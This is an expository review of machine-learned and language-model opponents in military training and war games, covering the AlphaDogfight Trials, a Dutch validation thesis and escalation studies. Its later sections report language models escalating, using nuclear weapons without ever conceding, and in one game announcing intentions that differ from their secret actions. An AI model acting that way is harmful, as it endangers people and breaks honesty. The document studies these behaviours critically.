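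### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to test whether AI could learn to dogfight and earn pilots' trust. The trials are the best-documented case of an opponent trained by machine learning facing an expert pilot, although their purpose was not to train pilots.

Eight teams entered. In the August 2020 final, the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, fought five simulated duels against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. The program won 5–0, according to both DeMay and colleagues and DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's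 program, which came second, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

Heron's program won largely with head-on gun attacks, which DeMay and colleagues describe as "quick kills at the merge", the moment when two approaching aircraft meet. GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute and one of the losing entrants, remarked that this kind of shot is difficult and that fighter pilots don't typically use it. Some of what the program did is also against Air Force rules. According to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Air Force instructions tell F-16 pilots not to pass within 500 feet of each other in training and limit the angle at which they may attack with the gun. The program stayed within the F-16's physical limits but did not have to follow these instructions, which had shaped Banger's habits for years.

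The simulation itself made head-on attacks more attractive than they would be in the air, for at least three reasons.

The trials gave the programs perfect information. Pope and colleagues state that their program received the opponent's exact position, velocity and attitude with no simulated sensor error. DeMay and colleagues list this among the "unrealistic characteristics" of the trials. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who helped to present the event, told Aviation Today (2020) that the program's aiming was "superhuman" but that nobody has such information in real combat. The organisers tried to offset this advantage by giving Banger a virtual reality display with data intended to match what the program received. But a person has to read a display, and GTRI pointed out that fighter pilots don't normally train in virtual reality.

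The gun was also simpler than a real one. It fired no bullets, and an aircraft did damage simply by pointing its nose accurately enough at an opponent within range. This suits a program that can correct its aim 50 times a second. Two aircraft approaching head on are within range of each other only briefly, and a real pilot would also have to allow for the bullets' flight time and scatter.

Then there is risk. Pope and colleagues name two ways to lose, which are taking too much damage from the gun and flying below 1,000 feet. A collision is not among them. The reward for their two shooting policies likewise included penalties for being shot and for flying too low but none for passing too close. A pilot who flies straight at another aircraft at several hundred miles an hour has an obvious reason to turn away early, and these programs had no such reason. (It is reasonable to suppose that the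 same went for Heron's program, which fought under the same rules, though Heron designed its own training.)

So the program's style was partly skill and partly a fit to one simulation. Such a fit can be so close that tiny changes affect the result. When Lockheed's team ran their program on a different type of graphics chip, its outputs changed by about a millionth, which was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss over the course of a fight. The team fixed this by cutting the numbers off after a few decimal places.

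Banger's behaviour hints at what a trainee might learn from such an opponent. He began by fighting as the rules required, then tried to work out the program's methods, and according to Air Force Magazine he survived longer in each round. In the last duel he got through the early passes by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane of the fight. He had begun to adapt within five fights, but nobody tested whether this would help or hurt him against a person. Some of it might well help, because an enemy in wartime doesn't follow US Air Force training rules either. But a pilot who learned to expect perfect aim in every head-on pass might give up good positions to avoid a shot that few people could make.

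### What pilots ask for

Swedish researchers interviewed three experienced pilots about simulated opponents, then surveyed 25 pilots from the Swedish Air Force and the aircraft manufacturer Saab. The 25 rated the importance of various abilities from 1 to 10 for three kinds of training. In basic training, a pilot who has flown another aircraft learns to fly and operate a new one. In tactical procedure training, the pilot uses sensors, data links and weapons in typical combat situations. In mission training, pilots practise whole operations as a team. The table sums up some of the ratings in words.

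| Ability of the simulated pilot | Basic | Tactical procedures | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can behave in a fixed, predictable way | Important | Important | Important, but opinions vary more |
| Shows advanced tactics | Modest | Higher | Very high |
| Challenges the trainee | Low | High | High |
| Performs realistically, with imperfect shots and evasions | Fairly low | High | High |

Pilots want a predictable enemy for basic training. Someone learning to operate a new radar needs a target that stays where the instructor put it, and a clever opponent would be a distraction. Memorising the target's route does not teach the trainee a wrong lesson about combat, because the exercise is not about the opponent. In a mission exercise, however, the same route would let the trainee win by remembering what came next. The pilots therefore wanted later exercises to vary between runs, partly so that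 trainees could not exploit weaknesses in the software.

The pilots also wanted simulated enemies to make mistakes. People who play the enemy in exercises sometimes make a small mistake on purpose and expect the trainee to take advantage of it. An opponent that always evades missiles perfectly gives trainees no practice at exploiting mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka suspected a similar gap in chess players who had trained against computers. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, since a program rewarded for winning will learn to make fewer mistakes.

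Two other wishes are hard to meet with opponents that use machine learning. For mission training, the pilots thought it very important that simulated enemies follow a given doctrine, the established way in which a particular air force fights. A program that finds its own way to win may not follow doctrine unless its developers build it in. For all three kinds of training, the pilots also rated highly the ability to explain a simulated pilot's decisions afterwards, such as why it fired a missile. An instructor can look up which rule a script was following, but a neural network contains no explicit rules of this kind.

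The survey covered only 25 pilots from one country, and it shows what experienced people prefer, not what helps trainees learn. But the ratings fit Wray and colleagues' argument that the behavioural fidelity a simulated enemy needs depends on the exercise. They treat fidelity as a function of how realistically the enemy behaves and how well its behaviour suits the training goal and the trainee's ability. In combat beyond visual range, the enemy only needs to look right on radar and can fly mostly in two dimensions. In a dogfight, the trainee watches every turn, so the enemy has to fly convincingly in three dimensions.

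### Matching the opponent to the trainee

The US Air Force Research Laboratory tried to produce better opponents in a programme called the Not So Grand Challenge, named for its modest budget. It sponsored eight companies, led by Aptima, to build AI pilots. Their methods ranged from hand-built models of human reasoning to deep learning. One company modelled personality and emotion so that its pilots could differ in their tolerance for risk.

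After two years of development and testing, Aptima reported results for seven AI pilots that had flown more than 70 scenarios with different starting positions, weapons, fuel and other conditions. The testers scored them on 11 measures, including kills compared with losses, shots at their own side, time within range of the enemy's weapons, and fuel and missile use. An AI pilot could fight well in one scenario and badly in the next, or be good at some tactics and poor at others, and none was the best in every scenario.

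Aptima's researchers proposed using this unevenness. Tennis players improve by practising with different partners at different stages, and a trainee pilot might do the same with a library of AI opponents. Aptima describes three ways an automated "librarian" could choose between them. The simplest is a rule that picks whichever program has done best in the situation the trainee is about to face. The second uses predictions by experts in training about which program will improve which skill in which trainee. The most complex is a statistical model that updates its estimate of the trainee's ability as scores come in, then selects both the next scenario and the next opponent. Aptima's *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees* announces a project to build the librarian.

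A library might also reduce gaming, because a trick that beats one program may fail against another. But the developers had designed these programs to win rather than to teach, and the tests measured how well they fought. The simplest rule would choose the strongest opponent for each situation, which could be the wrong choice for a beginner. Aptima warns that people learn little from an opponent who beats them every time. The scores may also be unreliable because, as of 2019, the opposing aircraft in the laboratory's test system were scripted, and a program could have scored well by exploiting a script, as trainees do. Only a trial with trainees could show that the matching improves learning, and Aptima's account doesn't report one.

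### Opponents in use by late 2026

Opponents built with machine learning have been slow to move from research into training. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?* (2021), van Oijen and Toubman, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, looked at the websites of nine software packages that military organisations use to create simulated forces. None mentioned machine learning. One reason was that researchers tended to build their own simulated worlds, and a program trained in one world doesn't easily move to another. Another was that a learning program needs a simulation that runs much faster than real time, and some of the military systems could not speed up at all or became inaccurate when they did. Van Oijen and Toubman hoped that military operators would be able to use machine learning for simulated forces by themselves within five to ten years.

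Three years later, Gorton and colleagues still described predictable enemies as the norm. Some of the most prominent work since the AlphaDogfight Trials has been on AI that flies real aircraft. The follow-on programme tested AI in the X-62A, a modified jet that the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped to fund. That skill could one day be used in a simulated enemy, but a program that flies well beside a pilot or in place of one is not necessarily a good training opponent.

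Fletcher (2026) reported in November, in *Air Force expands training with EARL, an AI-enhanced simulator*, that the US Air Force is extending its use of EARL, a virtual reality system, to spend less on fuel for training. A simulator can use AI in many ways, so the label "AI-enhanced" does not necessarily mean that a learned program flies the enemy. Public sources do not make clear how far any air force had replaced scripted opponents with learned ones in routine training by December 2026.

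### Evidence of harm in real flying

No published study appears to have measured negative transfer from simulated enemies to real flying. The harm is an inference from how these opponents behave and what pilots and instructors say about them. It is well documented that trainees exploit an opponent's script in the simulator, but nobody has shown that they try the same tricks in the air. There is even less evidence about opponents trained by machine learning, because the AlphaDogfight duels tested the program, not what the pilot learned.

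Wray and colleagues write that simulated enemies must be realistic enough to avoid both gaming and negative transfer. But they think practice against tactically realistic enemies probably does little harm, and that the main drawback of enemies that can't adapt to the trainee is that people learn less than they could. This would be weak positive transfer, a much milder problem than negative transfer. Minier and Lozé (2026), in *Optimising Skill Acquisition in Military Aviation*, argue that NATO air forces should design training around what carries over to combat, rather than simply have pilots fly more.

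Measuring the harm would be difficult. Payne's design for transfer studies can't be used when the real task is deadly combat. The nearest substitute is a live exercise against human pilots, but this is expensive, and its safety rules make it differ from war too. The harm could also be missed in overall scores, so researchers would have to look for particular habits, such as waiting for an enemy to brake. A more practical check is to ask experienced instructors to rate the simulated enemies, as Dutch researchers did.

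## Testing whether a simulated opponent is good enough: a Dutch fighter study

In *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Toubman (2020) tested whether enemies generated by machine learning could replace hand-written ones in simulator training for Dutch F-16 pilots. Instructors watched recordings of both kinds and rated them on the same form. Toubman judged the two kinds equivalent on six of the nine questions. The result is weaker than it sounds, mainly because of the rule for deciding what counted as equivalent. But according to Toubman, it was the first such validation study for combat beyond visual range.

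### Two sets of enemies

For comparison, Toubman used four scripts that professionals had written for training simulations. Each script was a finite-state machine that controlled a group of four enemy aircraft, and the scripts differed mainly in the group's starting formation.

Toubman then generated a counterpart to each script with dynamic scripting, a learning method that gives every rule in a collection a weight and adjusts the weights according to results. It worked as follows:

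1. Toubman's starting material was the professionals' own scripts, broken up into separate rules, plus variants with altered numbers. A rule to turn 90 degrees one way, for example, gained a variant that turned 90 degrees the other way.
2. Four red aircraft used these rules to fight four scripted blue aircraft 40 times. The red team earned a reward of 1 if it defeated the blue team and 0 if it did not.
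3. The red team kept its weights and fought another 40 times, against blue aircraft that started in a different formation.
4. From each group made up of an original rule and its variants, the program kept the rule with the highest weight. These rules together formed the new script.

An early version did not organise the rules into states. When a red aircraft was attacking one opponent while another attacked it, small movements could make it switch back and forth between attacking and defensive rules. Toubman thought this behaviour might even work well against other programs but that it was too unlike a human's to use with pilots, and changed the method to produce finite-state machines.

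The new scripts were therefore closely related to the old ones, which made the two more likely to look alike. The study provides little evidence about opponents that learn to fly from scratch, such as the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials.

### The flights and the ratings

Over three days, five teams of four flew against the simulated enemies. The teams came from 16 serving F-16 pilots, plus a former pilot who stood in for one who had to leave. A full session had eight fights in random order, four against each kind of enemy, and the pilots did not know which kind they were facing.

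Five weapons instructors from another air base rated recordings of the fights. A trial run had shown that nobody could get through all 33 recordings in three hours, so Toubman used only the 16 from two teams that had completed all eight fights, and gave each instructor ten of them. The thesis indicates that the instructors did not know who or what had written the behaviour either. They did know how experienced the pilots were, because instructors in the trial run had said they couldn't judge an enemy's intelligence without knowing this.

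Toubman wrote the form's nine statements with four former instructor pilots. The statements covered how much the enemy challenged the pilots, how aware it seemed of its surroundings and how realistic it was. Instructors rated eight of them from 1 (never) to 5 (always) and the ninth from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The original plan was to tie the points on each scale to specific observable events, but the group could not find events that would settle the score for a whole fight. The ratings therefore depended on the instructors' judgement, which made some of them uncomfortable because they had learned in training to work with measurable quantities.

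### Why finding no difference is not enough

In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes that two averages are the same and looks for evidence against this. If the evidence is too weak, the result is "no significant difference". This may be because the averages really are alike or because the study was too small to detect a difference. With only a handful of ratings, the scores for a good opponent and a poor one may not differ significantly.

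An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, called δ, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least that large, and the researcher needs evidence that it is smaller. Toubman used the standard method, which consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of −δ or below and the other to rule out a difference of δ or above. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval of the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. For fairly large samples:

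90% interval = difference ± 1.645 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. Suppose that instructors use a five-point scale, the margin δ is 0.5, and machine-made opponents score 0.2 points higher than hand-written ones. If the standard error is 0.15, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, which fits inside the margin, so the two kinds count as equivalent. If the standard error is 0.25, the interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.61. The test then fails to show equivalence, because the true difference could be more than half a point. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, since 0.2 is less than two standard errors.

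### Six statements out of nine

The table gives the average ratings in the Dutch study. Each difference is the machine-generated average minus the professional one, so a positive number means the instructors saw more of the behaviour in the machine-generated enemies. Most averages are based on 28 ratings for the professional scripts and 24 for the machine-generated ones.

| What the enemy did | Professional | Machine | 90% interval of the difference | Verdict in the thesis |
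|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced the pilots to change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | −0.21 to 0.64 | Equivalent |
| Forced them to change how they used their missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | −0.23 to 0.76 | Equivalent |
| Came close enough to affect their tactics | 3.18 | 3.92 | 0.23 to 1.25 | Different |
| Threatened them when they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | 0.03 to 0.87 | Undecided |
| Reacted to their positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | −0.17 to 0.43 | Equivalent |
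| Reacted to the area their missiles could reach | 2.75 | 3.33 | 0.21 to 0.95 | Different |
| Moved in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | −0.48 to 0.25 | Equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | −0.25 to 0.45 | Equivalent |
| Tested their combat skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | −0.50 to 0.12 | Equivalent |

The machine-generated enemies scored higher on both statements that showed a clear difference. Toubman took this as a sign that they were more challenging and concluded that they were valid for training "to a moderate extent".

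The trouble lies in the margin. Toubman had no regulator or earlier study to supply one, so the thesis calculates a separate δ for each statement from the ratings themselves, using a formula by the linguist Tom Juzek:

δ = 4.58 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the average number of ratings per group. (The thesis prints the formula without the square root, but its margins match the formula only when the square root is included.) The standard error of the difference is about s × √(2/n), so δ is always about 3.2 standard errors. The 90% interval extends about 1.7 standard errors either side of the difference. A statement therefore passes whenever the difference is less than about 1.6 standard errors, however few ratings there are.

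This largely defeats the purpose of the test, because a smaller study has a wider interval but also gets a wider margin. In the example above, the study with a standard error of 0.25 would get a margin of about 0.81 instead of 0.5 and would pass. An ordinary test finds a significant difference at about 2 standard errors, so "equivalent" in the thesis means little more than "not significantly different".

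The margins in the thesis range from 0.59 points to a full point on a five-point scale. With a fixed margin of 0.5, only three statements would pass, those on reacting to the pilots' positions, realistic movement and intelligence. The one on testing combat skills would miss by 0.002 points. A margin of half a point is also arbitrary, but it does not widen when the data get worse. The pass for realistic movement is doubtful too, because several instructors found that statement unclear or said they had no way to judge it.

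The calculation also assumes that the ratings are independent, but they all came from five people watching 16 recordings, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

Even if the new enemies had clearly passed, the test would have shown only that they were as good as the old ones. The instructors rated the intelligence of the professional scripts at 2.86, slightly below "sometimes". The form also had no statement about predictability, the fault that lets trainees learn to beat a script. A trainee who fights an enemy twenty times will notice that it always responds in the same way, but an instructor who watches it once or twice hardly will.

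### When experts disagree

Toubman measured agreement among the instructors with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average of all five instructors' ratings had a value of 0.65, which is usually considered moderate. The same statistics imply a value of about 0.27 for a single instructor, so an air force that asked only one expert could get quite a different verdict by asking another.

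A much larger experiment found the same problem with simulated ground combat. In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, Darken and McGinnis, 2004), 182 US infantry officers watched the same simulated soldiers attack and defend a village, then answered 159 questions about the soldiers' performance. The officers' answers were inconsistent with one another on nearly a third of the questions.

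The rating scale also affected the result. The researchers converted all answers to a range from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.667. Officers who could only answer pass or fail gave the soldiers' individual skills an average of 0.82 or 0.92, depending on whether they believed they were watching a computer simulation or real people. Officers with five-point or seven-point scales gave averages between 0.48 and 0.67 for the same behaviour.

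Goerger and colleagues classified 53% of the officers as biased in at least one of four ways. Some stuck to their first verdict whatever they saw next, and others gave no definite answer to a fifth or more of the questions. The most common bias, at 30%, was giving an overall verdict that did not match the officer's ratings of the parts. Calling this a bias seems harsh, since an officer may reasonably think that one fatal mistake outweighs ten things done well. When the researchers excluded every officer they had classified as biased, the average score for individual skills rose from 0.68, a narrow pass, to 0.80, a comfortable one. The choice of which experts to exclude can therefore affect the result.

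Their main remedies are to train the experts first and to define each point on the scale exactly. The Dutch group tried the second and gave up on it. Defining the points is easier for infantry drills, where the US Army already has written standards, than for an air battle in which the right move depends on what seven other aircraft are doing.

### Other ways to check

Having experts watch and rate is only one of the available checks. The table compares it with three others.

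| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Experts watch and rate the opponent | Obvious errors, and whether the behaviour seems to suit the exercise | Whether trainees learn from it |
| Judges guess whether a person or a program is playing | Whether anything visible gives the program away | Whether what gives it away matters for training |
| Researchers compare the program with recordings of experts | Where its actions differ from theirs, and by how much | How it should act in situations that nobody recorded |
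| Trainees practise against it, then face a new test | Whether the practice helped or harmed them | Which feature of the opponent was responsible, unless the groups' opponents differ only in that |

The blind guessing test is a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, reviewed its use in video games, where a contest called the 2K BotPrize introduced it in 2008. Judges are unreliable. In a study of the fighting game Street Fighter IV, the best human player scored only 0.67 out of 1 for human-likeness, and an adaptive program scored 0.64. In another study, judges were more accurate when they watched a character from outside than when they saw the game from the character's own viewpoint.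 The result of a blind test of simulated pilots could therefore depend on whether the judges saw a map of the fight or the view from a cockpit.

A program can also judge whether a player is human or a bot. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to do this on records of more than 93,000 matches of a tactical combat game. It correctly identified 81% of the human players, and 87% of the players it labelled human were human. They suggest that developers use such a network for quality control, improving their bots until it classifies them as human and then retraining it. A drawback for judging training partners is that the network may rely on differences that no trainee would notice or need to know about.

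Comparing simulated behavior with recordings of real people removes the need for judges. This works well in chess, where researchers can test an engine such as Maia one position at a time. Researchers have also made similar statistical comparisons between simulated and real patients. The method is harder to apply to an air battle, because as soon as the simulated pilot turns differently from the recorded one, everyone else would have reacted differently too, and the rest of the recording no longer applies. For this reason, Toubman considered it almost infeasible to compile a set of correct responses. Recordings of a likely enemy's pilots, who matter most, are also hard to get.

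Only the last check measures learning. Toubman considered comparing pilots' skills after practice against each kind of enemy, but dropped the idea because it would have required choosing a task, measures of performance and a training schedule. The thesis ends by recommending that researchers measure the training value of simulated enemies. One way would be to randomly assign pilots to train against one kind of enemy or the other, then have them all fight human opponents new to both groups. No such trial seems to have appeared by December 2026, nor any repeat of the Dutch study with enemies based on deep learning.

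### Convincing opponents that teach badly

An opponent can pass for human and still be a poor training partner. According to Świechowski and Ślęzak, players look human partly because they do things unrelated to winning, such as stopping to admire the scenery or running in patterns for fun. Adding such behaviour to a simulated enemy might fool a judge without teaching a pilot anything. People also differ widely in skill and style, so a simulated enemy could pass as human by flying exactly like a Dutch F-16 pilot, even though the trainee is preparing to face someone with different habits and orders.

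One of Toubman's instructors remarked that some manoeuvres by the machine-generated enemies were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no direct tactical advantage. Such manoeuvres might be useful in an exercise on reacting to surprises, but in one on recognising an enemy's intentions, a pilot might learn to look for meaning in moves that have none.

Developers sometimes skip these questions and treat winning as proof of human-like behaviour. Ganger and Leal (2022), in *Achieving Intelligent Behavior in Multi-Domain Electromagnetic Warfare Environments*, trained three programs by self-play in a simplified game of transmitting and jamming radio signals, and described the behaviour as human-level. The programs won all 60 test games against a hand-written opponent that the researchers called relatively weak. The researchers' only other evidence was their own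 inspection of the programs' strategies. They did not test the programs against people or have outside experts rate them.

The programs learned some clever strategies, such as threatening to transmit on two channels and then using whichever one the opponent had not jammed. But one program also opened by transmitting on a channel that the receiver could not pick up. Ganger and Leal think this was probably because the reward depended only on winning, so a pointless move was not penalized. A trainee who met this opponent might waste time trying to work out the purpose of the signal.

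### Military rules

The US military's main policy on validation, the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), distinguishes it from verification and accreditation. Verification checks that a simulation matches its developer's design. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a specific intended use, so approval for one purpose does not carry over to another. Under such a rule, American Airlines' rolling exercise would have needed a separate check before it was used to teach pilots about wakes.

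The policy also requires the military to keep validating a simulation for as long as it is in use, and to record its known limitations and the criteria for accepting it. The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority for validating simulated foreign forces. The agency is well placed to judge whether a simulated pilot fights as a foreign air force would, but that doesn't establish whether trainees learn the right things from fighting it. The policy sets no particular method or pass mark for human behaviour.

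Newer documents cover related topics. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies to simulations used in testing rather than training. A Department of Defense guidebook for test engineers (2025) recommends good practices but expressly does not prescribe any method as standard. The U.S. Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025) updated the Army's validation policy that May.

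Older official guidance dealt directly with simulated people. Goerger describes its seven tasks in *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations*. Validators first decide what the model must do and collect knowledge about real behaviour to compare the model with. They then check the theory behind the model, the knowledge stored in it and the finished program, concentrating on the most complex parts. In practice, the most common method was to have experts watch the model.

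A person can check the knowledge stored in Toubman's enemies, because dynamic scripting produces readable rules. With a neural network, Goerger considered it very difficult to do more than judge the behaviour by watching it. Validation therefore depends most on experts' opinions for the opponents whose internal workings are hardest to check.

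## Language models as commanders in war games for officers

A simulated fighter pilot mainly has to fly and shoot convincingly, but a simulated enemy commander has to pursue aims, judge what the other side will do, and decide whether to attack, wait or negotiate. Large language models can play this part because they can read an account of a crisis and write orders in reply. It is much harder to tell whether a real enemy would give the same orders. In some experiments, models have used nuclear weapons far more readily than governments have.

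### What a war game teaches

Officers play war games to practise making decisions with incomplete information while an opponent tries to defeat them. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) distinguish these teaching games from analytical games, which aim to answer a question, such as how a crisis over Taiwan might unfold. Most research on AI players concerns analytical games, so its results apply to officer education only indirectly.

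*Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes a teaching game at the U.S. Army War College in which teams of students play opposing sides in a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covers six months of crisis, the second two months of campaigning and the third 72 hours of combat. In each turn, the faculty issues an intelligence report and orders, and the teams have an hour to decide what to reconnoitre. They then present a plan, usually five to ten pages of text with a map. Umpires decide the outcome of the two plans, and the next turn starts from that result. Students can learn to infer an enemy's intentions from a few sightings, and they have to deal with the consequences of their earlier mistakes.

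Ruling on the outcomes of a war game takes a lot of work. Prussian officers in the early 19th century first used strict rules and tables, then a freer version in which an experienced umpire decided the outcomes. The War College returned to the freer version and had a language model help the umpires. The model compared the two plans, recommended an outcome and drafted the next intelligence report. The faculty decided the big battles and corrected facts the model had made up.

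In this first trial, nobody told the model how to judge a plan. The criteria it used, such as how well a plan combined different kinds of forces and involved allies, resembled the college curriculum that the faculty had uploaded. An umpire like this could teach students that a plan succeeds if it matches what the course teaches, regardless of what the enemy does.

### How a model plays a commander

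At the War College, students commanded both sides. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models do the commanding, in a simulation of eight nations. Each turn worked roughly like this:

1. The software gives the model a role description. It explains that the model makes military and foreign policy decisions for a nation named after a colour, and summarises that nation's history and goals.
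2. The software adds the state of the game, including past actions and changes in figures such as military capacity and national income.
3. The model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning. It then picks up to three of 27 possible actions, which range from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and can also send messages.
4. Fixed rules adjust each nation's figures. A second language model, acting as umpire, describes the consequences, and its description becomes part of the next turn's text.

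In an officer's game, the officer's orders would replace one model's actions. The model playing the enemy makes choices that depend on the text it learned from, its later training and its role description, which an instructor can change in a minute. Unlike the enemy in a scripted simulation, it has no written rule for when to attack, and it has not been rewarded for winning this particular game.

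### Air Force plans and the case for AI opponents

The U.S. Air Force's *RFI* (2025), a request for information from companies, describes a system in which an autonomous agent would represent "every entity" in a war and react to events as they happen. People could play against these agents or alongside them, and the agents could play each other at up to 10,000 times real-time speed. The system would use reinforcement learning for the enemy and language models for paperwork, such as drafting orders and transcribing commanders' discussions.

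According to an April 2026 update, the Air Force did not intend to follow up with a request for proposals. Work on the system, WarMatrix, has continued. Air Force Reserve Command reports that WarMatrix was first used in a two-week game with more than 150 participants, which ended on 27 March 2026. The first software release was scheduled for winter 2026, according to U.S. Air Force slides.

On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said that the department planned to use the same AI tools for both "blue", its own side, and "red", the enemy. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood also hoped to build personas of individual commanders to bring some of the confusion of war into the games. He acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that "adversaries may think differently than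 we do."

These plans mostly serve analysis and the design of future forces. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue for using AI opponents to teach. They object that trainees in scripted exercises learn to beat the script, the same complaint made about scripted fighter opponents. Human teams can play an adaptive enemy, but they need experienced staff and long preparation. AI could give more students more varied opponents, with instructors still in charge, although the ways a language model varies its play may not resemble a real enemy's.

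An AI opponent does not have to be a language model. Marine Corps University scheduled a tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 in which service members play against an AI commander. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the opponent uses game theory to generate and adapt its plans. A language model only helps players review their decisions afterwards.

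### Early comparisons with human players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same war game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three language models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, including their discussions. In the game, teams first advised a US president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. After a new American weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, they advised on how to handle China's response.

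GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, the same weak standard that made the Dutch fighter opponents look better than they were. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more use of the new AI weapon to choose targets.

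The discussions were less lifelike than the decisions. Simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that the players had to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing all the members of a team as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's choices. An instructor therefore could not have made these models play a cautious or reckless enemy just by changing the players' descriptions.

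Rivera and colleagues used no human players. In each simulation, a single model ran all eight nations for 14 simulated days. All five models they tested showed some escalation, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback, according to a brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Developers would not normally offer such a model to the public, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what an officer would face.

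### Newer models

Both early studies used models that are long out of date. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other or against copies of themselves. In every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation.

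| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It ended up there twice, both times because the game occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to represent accidents. But none of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. Their most conciliatory move was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7% of their moves.

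GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. There were no human players, so the study cannot show how much of this behavior came from the models and how much from the game.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the game matters more. Their models played two nuclear powers in a border dispute and found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons. Red used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told it to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models also described moves freely, while Payne's picked from a menu, and League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference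 between the studies mattered.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, found almost the opposite of what Payne described. They gave six recent models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis simulations run by US universities. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about how to beat an adversary. Like the students, they still chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

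In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which was hardly better than chance. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

This result may be weaker evidence against language models than it looks, because the study seems to have had only one group of students for each role, and a second group might have disagreed with the first just as often. Agreeing with the students also would not show that a model commands well, since they were not officers.

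### What officers might wrongly learn

An officer who practised against a rival like the models in Payne's games would find that it never conceded anything when offered a way out. The officer could conclude that such offers are a waste of time, or that it is safest to strike first, and would get no practice in recognising a rival who wants to settle. An officer who always faces a rival concerned with stability, like the models in Solopova's study, may not learn to notice deception.

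An officer could also learn a tactic that works only under certain conditions. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In two games with deadlines, Gemini was still relying on that restraint when GPT-5.2 launched the final attack. Officers who practised only against the restrained version could make the same mistake.

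Uniformity is a risk even if each decision is sensible. Solopova and colleagues found that the models agreed slightly more with one another than with the students. If a whole class faces the same model, every officer may prepare for the same way of thinking. In Nextgov's *Adding generative AI to wargame training can improve realism*, Pete Morrison, an executive at a military simulation company, warned that using AI too prescriptively to model an opponent's strategy could erode officers' creative thinking.

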